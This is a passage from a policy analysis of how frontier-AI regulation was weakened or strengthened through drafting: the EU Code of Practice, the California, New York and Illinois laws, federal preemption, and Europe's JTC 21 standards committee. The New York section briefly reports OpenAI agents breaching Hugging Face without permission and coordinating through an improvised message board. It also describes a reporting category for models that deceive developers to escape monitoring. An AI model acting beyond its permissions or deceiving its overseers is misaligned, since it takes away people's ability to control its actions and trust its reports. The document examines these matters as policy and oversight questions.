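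In other cases, developers' objections seem to have been sound. The second draft included numerical performance indicators, such as a target that 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier be state of the art. The industry paper warned of perverse incentives, and the drafters dropped the indicators from the third draft because companies could game them. A company could meet the 80% target by running fewer old tests, without learning more about its model. The paper also objected to six-monthly reports. The third draft replaced fixed six-monthly re-evaluations with more flexible triggers, so that companies would not repeat work unnecessarily.

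The drafters accepted an argument that went against companies' convenience when they lengthened the retention periods, but keeping records for five years is a small burden for a developer. Developers seem to have won most clearly on public disclosure and the compulsory list of risks. On outside evaluation they got concessions but not their main demand, and they kept the freedom to set tiers, which the drafters had never seriously threatened.

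Soder and Prović identify another loss for developers' critics. The second draft had a full commitment on whistleblowers, and the third had a shorter promise not to retaliate against them. The final text relies instead on an existing EU directive that would probably not protect staff in the United States. Most people who work on frontier models are based there, including the OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. At least part of the explanation for the change is unrelated to developers' interests, since some participants had argued that paraphrasing the directive in the Code would create legal confusion.

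The industry's requested wording and the drafts match most closely on copyright, which is outside the safety chapter. The industry paper proposed that companies be required to make only "reasonable efforts" to check third-party training data and respect authors' opt-outs. The third draft used that phrase for the data checks but asked for "best efforts" on some kinds of opt-out. A source at a non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Developers may therefore have used much of their influence on copyright rather than safety.

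The Code came under political pressure as well as company lobbying. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code, after Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that European regulation could kill AI. The Commission had also made competitiveness a priority and promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". A change that suited Google could have come from Google, Washington or the Commission's own policy, and the drafts alone don't show which. Dated minutes of the developers' workshops would help by showing which requests the drafters heard and how they responded at the time.

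The industry did not see the outcome as a victory. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include several of the largest technology companies, said the final text imposed a disproportionate burden. Such complaints are weak evidence that the burden is excessive, since companies have a reason to complain about any rule they want relaxed. Nemitz and Oueslati note that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under European privacy law, and now processes hundreds of thousands of them.

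### Refusing to sign as leverage

Meta told the Commission in early 2025 that the second draft was "regulatory overreach". The company's chief lobbyist said in February that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures, and that officials would therefore concede "enough to get them to sign".

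Nemitz and Oueslati agree that the tactic worked on some officials but argue that it should not have. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act, and showing that its own methods are as effective as the Code takes more work than signing. The Commission could also have given the Code general validity without signatures, making it the official way to assess compliance. They add that an American court might treat a refusal to follow the Code as negligence if a model later caused harm, though no court had yet tested this.

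Their reply is legally convincing, but in a negotiation, what the other side stands to lose also matters. The Commission wanted to show that its rules were compatible with innovation, and a Code that no leading American developer had signed would have embarrassed it at home and in Washington. That could give a reluctant company influence, as in the model of collecting signatures, even if the company would be worse off not signing.

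The legal backstop was also weaker in the short run than Nemitz and Oueslati imply. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so a company that stayed outside the Code during that year risked little.

Companies have another reason to threaten not to sign. Non-signatories must show that their own methods are as good as the Code, so a weaker Code lowers the standard for them too. A company could win concessions, still refuse to sign, and keep most of the benefit.

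The record only partly supports the view that companies won concessions by threatening not to sign. The third draft came a few weeks after the threats and contained the largest concessions. Google signed the final text, as one would expect if it had received enough concessions. But Meta did not, even though the third draft had relaxed several of the duties that companies disliked. Nemitz and Oueslati suspect that American companies were refusing partly to show support for their own government, in which case no change of wording could have secured Meta's signature. The drafters also made their large changes in March after reading 336 responses to the second draft, and many of the respondents would have requested similar changes without any threat.

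### Signatories and enforcement

A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* reports that several leading companies had already signed the Code or said they would when the AI Office published the final text. OpenAI and Mistral were among the first. By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha were also on the list. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had lobbied against binding rules on models in 2023, had both accepted the Code that resulted from those rules.

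Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the other parts, copyright in particular. The safety thresholds were evidently not the obstacle for xAI, which is unsurprising because it could choose their level.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code was adequate. The final text describes adherence as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, not as conclusive evidence of it, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory's tiers are too lax.

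artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission may demand information, require access to a model or order its recall. The Hugging Face breach became public 12 days earlier. By early December 2026 these powers were four months old, a short time for a contested investigation to end in a fine. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time their developers will probably have retired many of them.

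Outsiders will find it hard to follow what happens in the meantime. Signatories send the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, including their reasons for each decision to release, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. If a company raises one of its risk tiers shortly before a release, it should send the AI Office the updated framework and an explanation of the change within five business days. The public may learn of the change only if the company or the Commission chooses to disclose it.

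## Frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois, version by version

State bills are a second place to look for drift. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier AI, and many of the versions are public. After winning votes in both chambers, the sponsors still had to satisfy a governor who could veto the bill.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

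California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the successor bill, Newsom accepted that the matter was urgent but wanted rules that rested on evidence and could change with the technology.

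Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their final report, in June 2025, took "trust but verify" as its principle and did not endorse any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safeguards and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also advised policymakers to make sure they could later change the number at which a threshold is set, or replace what the threshold measures.

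Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate had passed it 37–0 in May. In July Wiener rewrote it around the experts' recommendations. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the experts' report "perhaps gave the green light" for the rewrite. The Senate's unanimous vote came before Wiener added the transparency rules, so it is weak evidence of support for them.

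The bill changed again before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In August it still required annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex, an automated tracker of legislation. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that late amendments removed the audits, cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections and relaxed the reporting rules.

| Provision of SB 53 | Summer 2025 | As signed |
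|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

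The change in the last row attracted little attention, but it means that under the signed version legislators must pass another law to move the 10^26 threshold. The experts had wanted a threshold that policymakers could adapt over time.

Who asked for these changes is hard to establish. Wiener did not respond to the Public Press's request for records of contact with industry, and officials in the legislature declined to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The Senate analysis lists 48 organisations that supported the bill by 9 September, most of them safety, labour and civil society groups, and eight that opposed it, all business associations. Anthropic, which spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, was the only major developer to support it publicly.

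Removing the audits suited the bill's opponents, and the Public Press reports that industry lobbyists had complained to Wiener about early versions. But Newsom had vetoed a bill with audits the year before, so Wiener had reason to remove them even without lobbying if he wanted Newsom's signature. Without the correspondence, it is unclear from the California texts who was responsible for the change.

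### How a New York governor bargains after a bill has passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it to go further than California. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it until December, which New York's procedure allows.

Once a New York governor formally receives a bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on "chapter amendments" with the sponsors. To seek amendments, she sends the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline, and they negotiate in private. If they agree, she signs the bill that the legislature passed, and the sponsors promise to pass a second bill in the new year that rewrites it. Because the sponsors would otherwise risk a veto, the governor can obtain changes that neither chamber has debated.

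Hochul sent her redline on 9 December 2025. It replaced the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, nearly word for word, according to two people who had seen it and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of them described the message as "Take it or leave it." Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* gave a similar account. The legislators would not accept the redline as it stood, and neither side moved for some days. They then compromised, and Hochul signed the original act on 19 December with a memo recording the deal.

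At that point the legislators were in a stronger position, at least on paper, because the original act would take effect on 19 March 2026, with all its stronger terms, if they failed to pass the amendment. They passed it as promised, presumably because they will need the governor's signature on other bills. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so the original text may briefly have been in force.

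### What changed in the RAISE Act

The table compares the bill the legislature passed, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amended law, from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The middle column relies on press accounts of the redline, including City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
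|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Illegal if it would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Reportable incident | Critical harm, or an event such as stolen weights that is evidence of increased risk | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
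| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline, because a short deadline does little if few events are reportable. The original bill required developers to report stolen weights, a serious failure of their controls or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amended law has four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

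The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It applies even if no harm has occurred. The Public Press overlooks this category when it describes the new definition as applying only after harm.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 came before New York's law took effect, but it is a useful test of the two definitions. The agents acted without permission, so the original bill would probably have required a report. Since nobody is known to have been injured, reporting under the amended law would depend on whether the agents, which coordinated through an improvised message board, had deceived OpenAI. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue that they had not.

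The revenue test exempts some developers from the fullest duties. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example. Such a developer must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model if it trains with more than 10^26 operations. But under the amended law, only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The amendments also removed the attorney general's explicit power to seek a court order against a developer, which the original bill included alongside fines.

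The original bill also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Its sponsors wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. The amended law has no such rule.

Other parts of the amendment are stricter than the bill it replaced. A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, down from 100 or more. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also disclose their owners and help fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. California's law gives no agency comparable rule-making power, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

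Cooley also lists an annual audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions New York dropped in March. Neither was in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, so Hochul cannot have negotiated their removal in December. They may come from an earlier version of the bill.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

All three state laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. None of the laws sets those thresholds. New York's sponsors strengthened the wording by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this assessment, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" the assessment.

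The ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" would have set a risk threshold, though not a numerical one, and the attorney general and the courts would have decided where it lay. Hochul removed the ban, which left only the thresholds that developers set for themselves. A company must publish a summary of its safety test results, but the law does not stop it from releasing a model that did badly on those tests.

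A respectable argument against the ban is that a developer could not know before a release what a court would later call unreasonable, and that after a disaster almost any decision to release looks unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", a common difficulty in law. A numerical limit would have been clearer, but legislators had no agreed way to measure the risk.

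New York and California can both fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives the developer's threshold some legal force, but it also gives the developer a reason to set the threshold high or describe it loosely, so that it is hard to break. In New York, a developer can change its threshold if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

### Lobbying, letters and a poll

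The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed RAISE. In 2025 it signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York, according to state records reviewed by Transformer. It spent over $100,000 more on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills, and its Google ads about RAISE appeared more than six million times. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill.

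A much larger fund, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. In the week of the redline, it began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Most of its money was for elections around the country, so the $100 million does not show how much the industry spent on RAISE. The ads may still have influenced Governor Hochul. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one of Lapowsky's sources, who disliked her proposal and was guessing at her motives.

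Supporters also raised money for Hochul. In October Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. The investor Ron Conway, who backs Leading the Future, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry association, held fundraisers for her too. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that sources suspect she left the bill on her desk for months to collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions, and nobody has traced any clause to a specific donation.

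The Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in support. The supporting letters came from safety groups, start-ups, independent experts and even some venture capital firms. They are good evidence of organised support, but people who write letters already care about a bill, and a few active groups can generate many of them.

The Public Press and Transformer also cite polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed RAISE. Neither names the poll's sponsor or gives the wording of the question. Both matter because few people will have heard of the bill before the pollster described it, and a description that mentions preventing disasters will get a different answer from one that mentions jobs. Most New Yorkers probably like the idea of safety rules for AI, but the poll doesn't show whether they would have preferred the June version to the March one.

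The letter-writers had no vote. Their support may have made an outright veto unattractive to a governor who faced an election in 2026, but she still signed a weaker law and called it a success.

### Whether New York's text drifted

On the main provisions, RAISE moved towards positions that industry had already taken. Dayen notes that Tech:NYC had told The New York Times it wanted the bill to resemble the California law more closely, and Axios reports that AI companies and start-ups had been asking for the same thing. Hochul's redline brought the bill closer to the California law by removing the release ban and the compute-spending test and cutting the fine for a first violation by 90%.

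Lapowsky's sources said the redline went beyond what Tech:NYC sought, since the association had told legislators that it preferred some of RAISE's language to California's. If so, lobbying alone does not explain the redline, because a governor who only wanted to satisfy Tech:NYC would have kept the wording it liked. Wholesale copying makes more sense if she valued having the same law as California, or wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already defended. However, the claim comes from unnamed people on one side of the negotiation, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

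The legislators' gains also suggest that the strongest party does not get everything. They restored the 72-hour deadline, tripled the fine for repeat violations and obtained the new office. Developers must also report an incident when they have good reason to believe it has occurred, whereas City & State says the redline would have required a report only once they were certain.

Bargaining theory may explain why Hochul made concessions after a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Large developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, so a copy of it would have given New York little beyond letting its own attorney general punish violations. A source told Lapowsky that there was little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". Sponsors who lose almost nothing from a veto can refuse the offer, but Hochul wanted to be able to say that New York was leading the country. Still, the sponsors recovered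 provisions that put fairly little burden on developers, and Gounardes told the Public Press that Hochul's office would not compromise on California's approach to incidents.

The comparison probably also misses some influence. Bores gave the leading AI companies one draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill, and says some of them offered "very substantive engagement". Their suggestions would already be in the June 2025 text. He says the venture capital groups that later fought the bill hardest had declined to comment on the drafts.

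The clearest way industry influenced New York's law may have been through California's SB 53, since developers did not have to win the same concessions again in New York. Lobbyists worked on SB 53 in the summer of 2025, and by December its final text was the New York governor's opening offer. The Public Press estimates that the provisions New York adopted match California's wording by about 95%.

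### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois legislators copied the same template in 2026 and strengthened it by adding the independent audits that California had dropped. Their Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three states' laws. Illinois uses the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test as California and New York, and its deadlines and fines match New York's. From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the audit report. Developers must run an anonymous internal channel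 for safety concerns, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and summarise the disclosures for directors every quarter.

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so one with a lenient threshold can still pass. But the audits would give outsiders more evidence of compliance than the company's word.

Illinois may count against the idea of drift, because it shows that a state can pass stricter terms after the industry has defeated them elsewhere. The votes came before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain them. But calling the audits a defeat for developers would require evidence that developers opposed them in Illinois, and some may not have minded. Anthropic already recommends outside review of safety arguments across the industry, and by 2026 large developers were preparing frameworks for two other states, so auditing those frameworks was a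 smaller additional burden.

Illinois's rule will also have effects outside the state, because a developer that hires an auditor to examine its framework is in practice having the same framework audited for California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the companies release the same models everywhere.

### The case for uniform rules

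Companies that operate nationwide would much rather have one set of rules than fifty. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this case at a Washington conference on 1 December 2026, as described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). States may define the same product differently. Their laws can also conflict, as when online safety rules require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it needs to do so. Schruers argued that the burden falls hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from a state.

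The argument about small businesses is weak for frontier AI laws, whose main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The argument about conflicting definitions is stronger in principle, but the three states have so far avoided the problem by copying each other. The remaining differences are smaller. A developer reports an incident to a different agency in each state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

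Few supporters of state laws dispute that a good federal law would be better. Bores told Transformer that the best version of RAISE would be a federal one but that "the optimal version is one that exists". Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the Washington conference that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Illinois's audits are one such approach. If Congress had set a uniform rule in 2025, it would probably have resembled SB 53 and not included audits.

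Uniform national rules could also be strict or lax, since Congress could apply Illinois's rules to the whole country or no state's rules at all. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued at the same event that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

### Federal preemption as an outside option

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A developer that dislikes a state bill can therefore lobby Congress or the White House. Having this alternative can affect negotiations over the state bill even if Congress never acts.

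Suppose, using invented figures, that a state could pass a law with a strictness of 0.7, but there is a 40% chance that Congress would cancel it without replacing it. The law's expected strictness is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. A legislator who believed Congress would leave a milder law alone should prefer one with a strictness of 0.5. The threat of preemption can therefore weaken a state law even without a vote in Congress.

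Federal preemption was still a threat while Hochul was negotiating. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans in Congress tried to use the annual defence bill to block enforcement of state AI laws. That failed, partly because some Republicans objected too, including the governors of Florida and Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley (IAPP, *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*). On 11 December, two days after the redline, Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

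It is unclear whether any of this influenced Hochul. People had already suggested SB 53 as a model for a national law, so copying it might have looked like the safer choice. But she presented her signature as defiance, writing that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The threat did not deter Illinois, which passed a stricter law when the executive order was already in force.

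Colorado is a better candidate for a state that yielded to lawsuits. Its 2024 AI law covered more than frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder, notice-based one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports this sequence. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado could have had its own reasons to rewrite the law.

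In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted to override state laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight, published a joint draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Critics thought the states were giving up too much. Fiefia later said of a three-year bar that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

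The sponsors rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk after objections from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill. A sponsor's press office has reason to advertise such a concession, but the text did move towards the group's position. The sponsors needed votes from both parties, so they could not easily ignore an organisation that Democrats might listen to.

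The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws that the federal bill it summarizes would displace. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. In return, the bill would go beyond all three state measures. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and every large developer would need an annual audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 90 days at a time.

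Under these terms, someone outside the company would have a say in how much risk is acceptable, which no state law now provides. The bill also measures a developer's size mainly by what it spends on AI, so it would cover some heavily funded companies that the states' revenue test misses. The official could raise the 10^26 compute threshold by regulation, but the summary describes no power to lower it, even though better algorithms make it more likely that the threshold will need to be lowered than raised.

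In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still with House committees, where it had been since 23 July, and Congress had not enacted the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House proposed in March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the FTC has no authority to declare this. The three state laws still stood, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

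The November elections changed what each side can expect if it waits. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. That makes a federal law that simply cancels state rules much less likely. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Developers that had hoped Congress would override state laws may now get a federal minimum with Illinois's audits on top, depending on who decides which law is more protective.

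## Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee, and what its members report

While independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a committee called JTC 21 was writing harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. These systems include software used in hiring, education, the courts and critical infrastructure. Article 9 of the Act requires the risk that remains after a company has added safeguards to be "acceptable", but does not define how much risk that is. The committee is therefore dealing with a risk threshold, though for particular uses of AI rather than for frontier models.

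### From request to Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up the AI standards committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them a formal request for AI standards in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The 2023 request listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Someone who wants to help write a standard normally joins a national body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany, and then one or more working groups. An editor in each group collects comments and drafts the text. Each national body decides its positions, and its head of delegation presents them at plenary meetings every few months.

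The committee takes most decisions by consensus. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral study based partly on attending the committee's meetings, found no fixed rule for what counts as consensus. Members described it as agreement among roughly two-thirds of countries, with no sustained, well-reasoned opposition. After public comment, the national bodies hold a formal vote in which some countries' votes count more than others'.

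If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's record of its laws, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

This presumption gives JTC 21 its power. A company may use another method, but must then defend it "line by line", according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026). Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier. Providers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only detailed test a system faces before it goes on sale.

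The European Commission controls the standards mostly through its legal powers. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials sit on the committee as observers. They explain the AI Act and review drafts, but do not write them. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the Act's requirements.

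### Who would decide what risk is acceptable

JTC 21 may leave companies to set their own thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot contain thresholds that make sense in every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards prescribe the tests and that separate standards for each sector set the limits. JTC 21's main project, the "AI trustworthiness framework", is a general standard. A member told Gornet that the framework's requirements are not precise enough to specify how high a threshold should be.

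Gornet heard industry members ask for risk-management standards that let companies choose their own thresholds. Some civil society members also wanted standards to stay general. They thought a standard should make companies explain their decisions, not define what respects a person's rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) give a legal reason for this view in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the context and requires a court's judgement, so following a technical standard cannot certify that the system respects those rights. Computer scientists, mostly academics, wanted as much technical detail as possible, to close loopholes.

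A final standard without numerical limits would therefore not by itself show that industry had won, though it would still let developers set their own thresholds, as the Code of Practice did.

### Three counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, and three sources on its membership give different results. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, used LinkedIn and other websites to find 143 people who claimed to be members or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. Gornet used an internal list of people registered with one working group. In March 2025 the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire.

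| Count | Who it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people identified online | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| Gornet | 218 people registered with one working group | About three-quarters private, including almost a third from multinational companies |
| JTC 21 questionnaire | Members of the working groups | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

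Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, but it sees no reason to expect a bias between groups. Consultants may be overrepresented, however, because they sell their knowledge of standards and so have more reason than most to advertise a seat on the committee. Even without any of the consultants, company employees would be the largest group, at 45% of the remaining 119 people.

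Gornet's figure of three-quarters includes more than companies, because "private" covers everyone outside government and universities, including consumer groups, trade unions and standards bodies. The questionnaire is hard to judge because only members can see its results. "Independent" members might include consultants, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer.

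The Commission has used different figures at different times. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put JTC 21's membership at more than 200, with no official breakdown, and accepted that industry had the majority. The Commission called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said civil society had many more experts on JTC 21 than on committees for other safety rules. A year later, the Commission cited to the Ombudsman the questionnaire as evidence of diversity.

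The Commission has a point about expertise, since the people who build AI systems know which tests are practical. But they can't work out from that knowledge how much risk a job applicant or a patient should have to accept.

The national committees may matter more than the European one, because the national bodies vote. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees on AI. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The Dutch committee had more members from branches of the electronics company Philips than from civil society organisations. The four groups that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can join JTC 21's discussions but have no vote.

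### What members say in interviews

Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 committee members between April and October 2024. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reports the same interviews, so the two publications are one body of evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards.

One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about 15 people were really active across all the working groups. The others mostly read documents and told their employers what was coming. If the estimate is right, a company with three full-time staff on the committee could supply a fifth of its active members.

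Large companies can afford such teams. Some employ a chief standardisation officer to decide which drafts matter and what to ask for, while academics and small firms have to fit the work around other jobs. One academic told Gornet that meetings took up to 11 hours a week and that colleagues followed two at once on two computers. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. EU grants help, but the European Trade Union Confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year to cover its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

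A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting a proposal and hearing objections within ten seconds from seven people from different countries, who all worked for the same company and reported to the same team leader. An anonymous expert gave Corporate Europe Observatory a very similar account, also with seven countries and one line manager. Both accounts may come from the same person, so it is safest to count them as one. Other members told Gornet that they had seen similar behaviour. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also said on the record that employees of one company had defended each other's comments from different countries.

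The rules make this hard to challenge. At plenary meetings, members have to give their name and country but not their employer, and the code of conduct forbids them to reveal anyone else's affiliation. Some working groups now ask people to state their employer, though a consultant can name the consultancy and leave out the client. Because decisions are made by consensus, seven objections from one company can look like opposition from seven countries, which may be enough to stop a proposal. The colleagues may sincerely agree on a technical point, but the other members need to know that they are hearing one company's view.

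Company employees can also lead national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, not the employer's, but can still exert influence in subtler ways. One member told the investigators that a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

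### The advantage of arriving with a text

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the discussion then starts from that text. If much of that text stays in the final standard, the company has little to change to comply, while its competitors may have to redesign their processes.

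International standards can also serve as ready-made texts. ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, began work on AI earlier, and agreements between the organisations give priority to international standards that meet European needs. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the relevant international standards, and six of those editors represented companies.

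The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI, which a Microsoft employee edited. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it to meet the Act's rules on quality management. Its defenders had an ordinary reason to want this, since one worldwide standard is cheaper to write and follow than two. But under 42001 a company sets its own performance requirements and then shows it has met them. The standard also focuses on risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights.

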